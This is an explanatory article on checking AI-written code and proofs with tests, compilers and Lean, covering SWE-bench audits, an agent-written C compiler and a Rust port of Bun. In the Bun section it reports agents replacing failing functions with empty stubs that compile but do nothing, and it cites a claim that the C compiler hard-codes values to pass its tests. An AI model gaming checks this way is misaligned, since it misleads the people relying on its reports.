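# Checking AI-written code and mathematics with tests, compilers and the Lean proof assistant

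## What a passing test and a checked proof each establish

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. If the agent writes a program or a proof, another program can often check it before any person reads it. The usual way to check code is to run it on inputs for which someone has written down the right answers. The usual way to check a proof is to run it through a proof assistant such as Lean, which mechanically checks every step. Both checks end in a pass or a fail, but a pass means something quite different for code than for a proof.

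### The tools

A compiler translates the whole text of a program into machine instructions for the processor before the program runs, while an interpreter executes the program as it reads the text. Both reject text that breaks the grammar of the language, for instance by leaving out a bracket, but they have no information about what the program is for.

A type checker, often part of the compiler, catches another class of mistakes. Every value in a program has a type, such as whole number, text or list of dates, and the type checker determines, without running the program, whether each operation will receive values it can handle. If a line adds the number 1 to the text "7", a Python interpreter stops with an error only when it reaches that line, which may not happen until the thousandth run if the line is in a rarely used branch. A type checker reports the mistake before the first run. But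 it does not catch a function that subtracts two numbers when it should add them, because the types are still correct.

A test would catch the subtraction. It runs the program on an input and compares the output with an expected result, for example by calling the function on 2 and 3 and checking that it returns 5. Large projects keep thousands of tests and rerun them after every change. Benchmarks for coding agents, such as SWE-bench, grade an agent's work by running a project's tests.

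A proof assistant is software in which people (or models) write theorems and proofs as code. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it as code in enough detail that a machine can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final check, which covers only whether the proof is correct. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, and that mathematicians still have to decide which theorems are worth having.

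### Specification, work, checker, verdict

Each of these checks involves a piece of work, a specification (the statement of what the work must do or prove), a checker (any program that accepts or rejects the work automatically) and a verdict. For a type checker, the specification is the declared types together with the rules of the language. For a test run, it is the list of inputs and expected results, and for a proof assistant, it is the theorem as someone has written it in code. Butler and Finelli write in their NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that software is correct or incorrect only "with respect to its specification".

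A false accept occurs when a checker passes work that does not do what was wanted, and a false reject occurs when it fails work that does. For example, a function that sorts a list of names but silently drops duplicates will be falsely accepted if no test contains a duplicate. A correct function will be falsely rejected if a test requires the names to be in capital letters, which nobody asked for. In both cases the checker ran correctly, but the specification was wrong.

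The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verdict to mean what it appears to mean. For a test run, it includes the interpreter or compiler, the hardware, the test code and the expected answers. For a Lean proof, it includes the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the hardware and the statement of the theorem. The proof's author is not part of it, which is why proof assistants attract people who want to use the output of a system they don't trust. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and so has a stake in it, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a kernel of a few thousand lines is small enough for people to audit completely, and that independent versions in other languages can be used to cross-check it.

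### A formula that passes forty tests

Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, in *Propositions*, a section of their MIT textbook, give an example that shows the difference between testing and proof with nothing more than school algebra. Take the formula n² + n + 41 and the claim that its value is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The first values are 41, 43, 47 and 53, all prime. At n = 20 the value is 461, also prime, and at n = 39 it is 1601, prime again. As a test suite in Python, with a function `is_prime` to hand, this comes to two lines:

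```python
for n in range(40):
    assert is_prime(n*n + n + 41)
```

The loop runs n from 0 to 39, and all forty tests pass. But the claim is false at n = 40, where n² + n + 41 is 40·40 + 40 + 41 = 40·41 + 41 = 41·41 = 1681, which is not prime. It also fails for infinitely many other values of n, because whenever n is a positive multiple of 41, each of the three terms is divisible by 41.

Running far more than forty tests can still miss a counterexample. In 1769 Euler conjectured that the equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive integers. Lehman and colleagues recount that the conjecture stood for 218 years, until Noam Elkies found a solution with a = 95,800, b = 217,519, c = 414,560 and d = 422,481. They also mention the equation 313(x³ + y³) = z³, whose smallest solution in positive integers has more than a thousand digits, so a search that tried candidates in order of size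 would never reach it in practice.

A weaker claim about the same formula, that its value is always odd, can be proved. The sum n² + n equals n(n + 1), the product of two neighbouring whole numbers. One of the two is even, so the product is even, and adding 41 makes it odd. This argument covers every n, including numbers too long to write down. A sound proof checker would reject any attempted proof that the value is always prime, because that statement is false and a false statement has no valid proof.

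A machine-checked proof guarantees only the statement proved. The oddness proof, for example, is correct but establishes the wrong property for someone who wanted a source of primes. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true of the statement proved if the trusted base is sound. In his own hypothetical case, an AI system rewrites a library for encrypted connections. The code passes every test, but its running time varies slightly with the bits of the secret key, so an eavesdropper who measured it could learn something about the key. Trying to prove that the running time does not depend on the key would expose the flaw, but proving that the library returns the right outputs would not, just as the tests did not. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, adds that it is often unreasonable to assume that a formal specification captures what the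 engineers informally required.

The best-known statement about the limits of testing comes from Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that tests serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Taken literally, this is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes that running every possible input does prove correctness when the set of inputs is finite. The forty tests above, for example, prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for n from 0 to 39. Dijkstra knew this, but he pointed out that there can be too many inputs to test. A circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance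 which, so it has to be right on all of them. Dijkstra concluded that anyone who wants certainty must reason about the mechanism's structure, which is what a proof of correctness does.

### How much a run of passing tests is worth

Short of certainty, tests can still support a statement about how often a program fails. Let p be the probability that the program gives a wrong answer on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. One such test passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is large, a clean run is unlikely. So ask at which value of p a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

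(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/N, which is known as the "rule of three". After N random tests with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, which is 1% for 300 tests and 0.1% for 3,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 3/N, all N tests would pass less than one time in twenty.

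Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials in which no patient suffered a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool such trials, recommends it for samples above 30, along with considering how thorough the methods for detecting the effect were. Software testers could ask the same about their tests. A test can miss a failure if its expected answer is wrong or if it compares too little of the output, and the rule does not correct for missed failures.

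Stricter reliability claims quickly require much more testing. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, which is Littlewood's figure for safety systems. Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would have to run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years. Large programs are harder to get right because every part must be correct. In Dijkstra's simple model, a program with a thousand components, each with a 99.9% chance of being correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

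All of this assumes that the tests are numerous, drawn at random from real use, and inaccessible to whoever wrote the code. Test suites for AI-written programs often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

With few tests the bound is nearly empty. Ten clean random tests leave a failure rate of 25% entirely possible.

Hand-picked tests put no bound on the failure rate. If the forty inputs that the prime formula passed had been a random sample, the rule would have put its failure rate below about 7.5%. But they were the first forty whole numbers, and the formula fails for fourteen of the first hundred. Forty random draws from that hundred would all have passed only about once in 400 attempts. Picking tests by hand can be an excellent way to find faults, and trying n = 41 in n² + n + 41 is enough to disprove the claim. But a clean run of chosen cases is little evidence of how often the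 program will fail on the rest. Littlewood describes this problem at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, whose main protection system ran on some 100,000 lines of code. The system was tested intensively, but the tests were not statistically representative of the demands it would meet in operation, so they supported no direct claim about its reliability. After weighing this and other evidence, the experts would not accept the failure rate originally required, one in 10,000 demands, and settled on one in 1,000.

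The formula (1 − p)^N no longer applies if whoever writes the code can see the tests. A program could store the forty primes in a table and return them on request, and it would always pass all forty tests even if it gave nonsense for every other input. De Moura, who is arguing for proof as the alternative, claims that a C compiler written by Anthropic's AI agents hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. A milder form of the problem can occur without any intent to cheat, because an agent that edits its code until the tests pass has fitted the code to those tests. Littlewood's advice for safety systems is to treat a program as new after each repair and count only the failure-free running since then. By that standard, the final clean run of a suite that guided the repairs is very little evidence. When one agent writes both the code and the tests, it can also build the same misreading of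 the task into both, so that incorrect code passes.

Even a good random sample will miss rare faults, and there may be many of them. Littlewood reproduces data from large IBM systems showing that about a third of all known faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

### Why checking is often cheap

Elkies's solution took 218 years to find, but a computer can confirm it instantly by raising four numbers to the fourth power and checking that three of the results add up to the other. In much of mathematics and programming, checking an answer is likewise far easier than finding it. Someone writing a proof has to find useful steps among countless possible ones, while someone checking it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Tests may run in minutes on a program that took weeks to write.

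Dijkstra's multiplier is one exception. Checking takes little work when the evidence is compact, such as a solution, a finished proof or a moderate number of test cases, but it takes a lot when the only evidence available is a search through every case. Someone must also know the right answers, and Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether a program's output is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

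The effort of checking matters more now because there is more work than people can read. De Moura reported in early 2026 that 25 to 30% of new code at Google and Microsoft came from AI systems, and that the Anthropic compiler, 100,000 lines long, took two weeks and cost under $20,000. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 250 hours to read it once. Mathematics had a version of this problem before AI systems wrote any proofs. The Simons Foundation article explains that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know and journals they trust. A new proof from a language model has neither a familiar author nor publication in a trusted journal to support it.

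Someone still has to read the specification for a mechanical check and judge whether it describes the right thing. The shorter the specification is relative to the work, the more reading the check saves. De Moura suggests keeping it short by using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For example, a few lines of code can test whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number greater than 1, while a fast test may take hundreds of lines of number theory. If a proof assistant confirms that the two programs always give the same answer, a person has to read only the short one.

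## How code and computed mathematical results are checked by running them

A coding agent rarely gets a program right in one go. It edits a file, runs something, reads the error messages and edits again, sometimes for dozens of rounds, and only then hands its work to a grader. Take a small invented case. A web shop splits its products into pages, and a customer reports that with 21 products and 10 to a page, the last product never appears. The function at fault is this one:

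```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page
```

In Python, `//` divides and throws away the remainder, so 21 products get 2 pages instead of 3. The project already has two tests for this function, which check that 20 products give 2 pages and that 0 products give 0.

### From a bug report to a verdict

The agent first calls the function on 21 and 10 to reproduce the bug. It then adds 1 to the result. Now 21 products get 3 pages, but both existing tests fail, because 20 products also get 3 pages and an empty shop gets 1. Next the agent tries `math.ceil(items / per_page)`, which divides and rounds up. The interpreter stops with an error because the file doesn't import the `math` module. The agent adds the import, reruns the tests, which pass, and stops. It hands over a patch, a list of lines to remove and add.

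SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, grades such a patch with tests that the agent cannot see while it works. Each task comes from a fix that the project's developers made and the tests they added or changed with it. The benchmark's makers ran those tests on the code before and after the fix and kept two lists. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the fix and passed after it, so they check whether a patch removes the bug. The pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check whether the patch has broken anything that already worked.

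To grade a patch, the benchmark's software starts a clean container, an isolated environment with the project as it stood before the fix and with fixed versions of the libraries it uses. It applies the patch, puts the developers' test files in place, runs them and reads the result of every listed test from the log. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. There is no partial credit, and a model's score is the share of tasks it resolves. In the invented case, the two patches that the agent tried would come out like this:

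| Test | List | Original code | Add 1 | Round up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 products, 3 pages | fail-to-pass | fails | passes | passes |
| 20 products, 2 pages | pass-to-pass | passes | fails | passes |
| 0 products, 0 pages | pass-to-pass | passes | fails | passes |
| Verdict | | | not resolved | resolved |

The clean container matters because an agent may install a library, leave temporary files behind or edit a test during a long session. A program that works only because of such leftovers will fail in the container, and edits to the graded test files have no effect because the developers' versions replace them. But the software runs only the test files that the developers' change touched, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a part of the project that those files don't test. A correct patch can also fail if the hidden tests require a detail that the bug report never mentioned.

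### What each kind of check can catch

The patch that rounds up has a bug that the three tests miss. Python's `/` produces a floating-point number, which holds about 16 significant digits. For 10¹⁷ + 1 products at 10 per page, the quotient loses its final 0.1, so the function returns one page too few.

The three tests above are unit tests, each of which covers a single input. A property-based test instead states a relation that should hold for every input, and a library such as Hypothesis generates the inputs:

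```python
@given(integers(min_value=1), integers(min_value=1))
def test_pages_fit(items, per_page):
    pages = page_count(items, per_page)
    assert (pages - 1) * per_page < items <= pages * per_page
```

The last line requires that the pages have room for all the products and that one page fewer would not, so nobody has to work out the expected answers by hand. Hypothesis is designed to include very large numbers among its inputs, which gives it a good chance of finding the rounding error. The version `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page` uses only whole numbers and passes. No shop has 10¹⁷ products, so whether the rounding error counts as a bug depends on what the function is for. Although the property is stated for all positive whole numbers, a run tests it only on the inputs drawn, about a hundred by default.

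Fuzzing needs even less of a specification. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and checks for crashes and hangs. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches, and keeps the inputs that reach new parts to mutate further. This works well on parsers, the programs that read structured text, because they must handle any input a user might give them. But a parser that returns the wrong result for a valid file will pass as long as it doesn't crash.

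In languages such as C and Zig, a program can read memory after releasing it and continue without crashing, using whatever data is there. Sanitizers are checks that the compiler adds to a program to expose such errors. AddressSanitizer stops the program when it accesses memory it should not, and LeakSanitizer reports memory that the program never released. Both check only code that runs, so they depend on tests or a fuzzer to exercise the program.

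Rust's compiler rejects many of the same memory errors before the program runs. It tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and when the program may release it. Rust also lets programmers mark blocks as `unsafe`, where they can do things the compiler does not fully check, usually to call code in other languages.

Differential testing gives two programs the same input and compares their outputs. It suits programs meant to imitate an existing one, since the older program supplies the expected answers. De Moura's idea is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. Differential testing applies this idea with less work, by running both programs on a million inputs instead of proving them equal. The comparison misses mistakes that the two programs share, and it reports a failure whenever the new program gives a better output than the old one.

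### Two large programs judged by existing tests

Two projects in 2026 relied on existing tests to check more code than anyone could read in full. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a toolkit for running, bundling and testing JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the agent-written C compiler that de Moura criticised. Both authors work for Anthropic, which makes the models they used and bought Bun in December 2025.

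| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | February 2026 |
| Work | 535,496 lines of Zig, translated into Rust | about 100,000 lines of Rust, written from scratch |
| Agents at once | up to 64 | 16 |
| Time | 11 days | two weeks |
| Cost of the models | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 |
| Main judge | Bun's own test suite | compiler test suites and real programs such as the Linux kernel |
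| Result | all tests passed on six platforms | 99% passed on most suites |

Sumner could use Bun's test suite unchanged because it is written in TypeScript, so the tests run the same way whatever language Bun itself is in. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. The agents first translated all 1,448 files without running anything. The compiler was run next and at one point reported about 16,000 errors. Separate groups of agents worked through the errors, and some took a shortcut by replacing functions that would not compile with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. Sumner changed the instructions to stop this.

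After that, the agents used the test suite to check the code. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and a day and a half later everything passed on Linux. Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests were actually running. Two other instances of the model also looked for faults in every change, without seeing the reasoning behind it. They found, for example, code that compiled but released some memory while a library was still using it.

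At least one test failed because the Rust port was better than the original. The test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, but the port needed less working memory for each level and could read the file. This was a false reject, because the test's author wanted to check that Bun didn't crash and used the error message as the sign that it hadn't.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust one, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, the Zig code adds a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that code in every build. In Rust, the equivalent assertion and the code inside it are left out of the version that users receive, so the file never reached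 the list and live reloading of some web pages broke. It still worked in the developers' own debug builds. In another case, an agent had left a placeholder value of 64 for the size of a storage block. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. A suite of small tests is unlikely to find a fault that appears only after the 270,272nd file name.

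Nineteen is small for a program of this size, but it includes only what people had noticed before the first stable release. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, the day the tests passed on all platforms, and wrote that he was not yet confident enough to release it. The stable version, 1.4, came out three months later, on 20 August. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen argues that the rewrite went badly, citing the release dates that Sumner and the Bun account announced and missed during those months, and more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision). Some of the delay may have had nothing to do with Rust, since version 1.4 included over 2,900 fixed issues and many new features, according to Bun (2026).

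In its notes for version 1.4.1, Bun labels at least 14 of the fixed faults as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less gave up too early, and a standard call for deleting a folder with its contents threw an error. The notes do not separate faults in the translation from faults in the other new code, so the 14 should not be added to Sumner's 19. More than a million comparisons did not catch these regressions. Bun's team has meanwhile added 1,517 tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun imitates, to the specification, and now runs them after every change.

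By Sumner's count, the port also fixed 128 bugs, which occur in the last Zig version but not in 1.4.0. In one of his measurements, the Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory after building the same project 2,000 times, while the Rust version levelled off at 609 MB. Prisma, a database company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, made a similar comparison with a script that had exposed a memory leak. The Zig version passed 900 MB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 MB for 4,096 rounds. By mid-July the port was also running on many machines. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

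Since the merge, a coverage-guided fuzzer has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. In October, Sumner (2026) announced another port in *Bun v1.4.3*, this time of a TypeScript type checker. The port passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. Judging by the experience with Bun itself, passing those tests makes a good port likely but does not rule out regressions.

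Carlini's agents had no old version of their program to translate, so he assembled the specification from other sources. He collected test suites written for other C compilers and added open-source programs that the new compiler should be able to build. He writes that most of his effort went into this testing environment, because an agent with a faulty checker will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up an automatic test run that blocked such changes.

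The Linux kernel needed a different approach because it couldn't be split into hundreds of small tasks like a test suite. It either started or didn't, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a form of differential testing. He compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, a long-established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler were probably fine. If it failed, the agents moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again until they had narrowed the fault down to a few files. This let each agent work on a different bug. Carlini also had to deal with pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, which this method could miss.

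The finished compiler builds Linux for three processor families, as well as the SQLite and PostgreSQL databases and the game Doom. But it does not build every project, and it calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kB and Linux's limit is 32 kB. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with all its optimizations on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimizations off, and a test that checks only whether a compiled program prints the right answer cannot reveal this.

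Tests cannot replace code review. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the remaining limitations but mostly failed. He adds that when tests pass, it is easy to assume the job is done, and that it rarely is.

### Checking mathematics by computation

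Running code can also completely settle some mathematical claims, most clearly claims that an object with certain properties exists, because the object itself is the evidence. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, searches for such objects in a loop much like the coding agent's. A language model changes a program, and the system runs it, scores it and keeps the better versions. AlphaEvolve improved a result on the kissing problem, the problem of finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

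Checking an arrangement of spheres in 11 dimensions takes only school arithmetic. If every sphere has radius 1, the centres of the outer spheres lie at distance 2 from the middle, and two outer spheres don't overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart, which means at least 60° apart as seen from the middle. Only the directions matter, so the arrangement can be given as a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, each marking a direction. The list is valid if no point is the origin and if no two points are closer to each other than the farthest point is to the origin.

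To see why, take two points x and y with lengths |x| and |y|. The square of the distance between them is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y, where x·y is the sum of the products of their coordinates. By the condition, this is at least |x|² and at least |y|². So 2x·y is at most |y|² and at most |x|², and therefore at most |x||y|. Since x·y equals |x||y| times the cosine of the angle between the two points, the cosine is at most ½ and the angle is at least 60°.

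In three dimensions, the twelve points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1 will do. Each has squared length 2, and the closest pairs, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), also have squared distance 2. The complete check in Python is short:

```python
from itertools import combinations

def valid(points):
    longest = max(sum(a*a for a in p) for p in points)
    closest = min(sum((a-b)**2 for a, b in zip(p, q))
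                  for p, q in combinations(points, 2))
    return all(any(p) for p in points) and closest >= longest
```

For 593 points, the program compares 175,528 pairs. The coordinates are all whole numbers, so the squared distances are too, and Python calculates exactly with whole numbers of any length. With floating-point numbers the result would be less certain, because the program could miss an overlap between two spheres that was smaller than the rounding error.

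Even a checker this small can contain a serious mistake. The expression `all(any(p) for p in points)` checks that no point is the origin. Without it, the function would accept the twelve points in three dimensions with the origin as a thirteenth, because the origin's squared distance to each of the others is exactly 2. Such an arrangement of thirteen spheres is impossible in three dimensions, so the program would have confirmed a false claim.

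The check proves that 593 spheres fit, but not that 594 are impossible, which would require ruling out infinitely many arrangements. If someone finds a larger arrangement, AlphaEvolve's will lose the record but remain valid. Proving an upper limit can be much harder than checking an arrangement. In three dimensions, anyone can verify the twelve-sphere arrangement with pencil and paper, but Isaac Newton and David Gregory were discussing in 1694 whether a thirteenth sphere might fit, and mathematicians had no full proof that it can't until 1953.

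A claim about all numbers is in the same position, except that a counterexample such as Elkies's can refute it. But running a computation could not confirm some kinds of counterexample. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 under repeated use of one rule: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. If some number led into a different loop, a computer could refute the conjecture by following that loop once round. But if a number led to larger and larger values forever, no run could show this, because however many steps the computer had completed, the sequence might still come down later.

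Mathematicians can sometimes turn a claim about infinitely many objects into a finite computation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They argued that any counterexample would have to contain one of a list of fewer than 2,000 configurations, then used a computer to help show that none of these could occur in a smallest counterexample. Running the program again rechecks those cases, but not the argument that the list is complete.

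## How often tests give the wrong verdict

Several groups have rechecked SWE-bench's verdicts to see how many were wrong, mostly on two versions of the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python tasks, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after 93 developers screened 1,699 candidates for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and they usually require longer changes. In both versions, the hidden tests come from the fix written by the project's own developers.

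### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly and had reached 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked every fault they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked features that the description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

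One task asks for a change to Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, so that its diagrams show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name from the developers' own fix that does not appear in the task description. A patch that draws the right diagrams but names its function differently fails with an import error. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests check three bugs that the developers fixed at once, although the description covers only one of them.

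OpenAI picked the problems that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have unfair tests, so the 59.4% does not hold for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the share of faulty problems in the benchmark would be 16.4%.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks for tests that are too strict. They gave two language models the task description and the tests, and used them to judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%, as too strict. In one of these, a date field in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters a very large year. Under the description, any fix that stops the crash is correct, but the test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0". To measure the models' error rate, they used 206 tasks that earlier audits and results had marked as unfair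 or fine. The two models together flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fine ones.

The 30 best submissions on the leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might be harder, so to check whether the tests were at fault, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed them passed. The 61% figure is therefore probably an overestimate of the share of patches that were correct, but the gap between the two figures suggests that many were.

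Some false rejects happen because the tests don't run reliably, rather than because of what they demand. The research institute Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs internet access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives its earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

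A model can pass an unfair test if the answer was in its training data. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of task descriptions or fixes word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

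In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these figures and excludes any faulty tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of Pro for strict tests alone, perhaps partly because they could not see the project's code, where an agent can sometimes find the conventions that a test expects.

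### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's figure for Pro also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient. The best models were already scoring 80.3% on Pro, more than the share of tasks OpenAI considered sound, so many of the broken tasks must have been possible to pass.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) made an early measurement for Verified in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches of three coding tools, not just the test files that the developers' fix had touched. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests that looked for differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and found some in 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not always an error, since the description may allow both behaviours. After inspecting 77 of the differing patches by hand, they estimated that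 about 11% of passing patches were wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

One of the rejected patches was meant to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it in case someone has stored it as a number. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues also classified 100 of the rejected patches. In the version they presented at the ICML conference, they attribute 46% to wrong logic and 29% to fixes that handle the main case but miss related ones.

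These numbers depend on the new tests being correct. Yu and colleagues checked their tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix. One test required some output to be at most 42 characters long, a limit the developers happened to have chosen. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before arriving at the 2,184. Without any new tests for the 53 tasks, the count is 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches.

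SWE-bench Pro has the same problem. Yu and colleagues sampled 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. In 97 of them, their stronger tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests. An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks found that lenient tests were the most common fault. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a cache, which stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or finds anything passes.

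### Too strict and too lenient at once

Tests can reject correct code because they demand too much at the few points they check, and they can accept wrong code because they leave everything else unchecked. Suppose the web shop's developers also made the page-counting function raise an error with the message "Invalid page size" when the page size is 0. A test that compares the exact wording rejects a patch whose message is "Page size must be positive". All the other tests use 10 products per page, so they accept a function that always divides by 10. Developers write such tests to confirm a fix they already have, so they have no reason to consider how someone else might fix the problem correctly, or what mistakes that person might make.

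The two kinds of error partly cancel out in a benchmark score. With Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests, each of the top 30 submissions would pass 33 to 60 more tasks, a gain of up to 12 percentage points. With Yu and colleagues' stricter tests, the top 30 lose 14.6 points on average. An agent's overall score can therefore be roughly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. The errors don't cancel out for someone who wants to use a particular patch. They also affect some agents more than others, and all 30 agents changed rank under the stricter tests.

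### What maintainers reject

A patch can fix the reported bug and still be rejected by the project's maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) without being told who had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for differences in reviewers' judgement. Even after this adjustment, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests.

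The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are false accepts by the benchmark's own standard, but the third is not, because SWE-bench's tests were never meant to measure quality. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's passed the tests, but maintainers rejected the additional ones for poor quality, so the share they would merge barely rose.

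The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models couldn't do better. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may be different for current models.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have merged a failed patch in only one task. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because METR's sample was small and not random, OpenAI had chosen problems that a model kept failing, and a patch can be correct without being good enough to merge.

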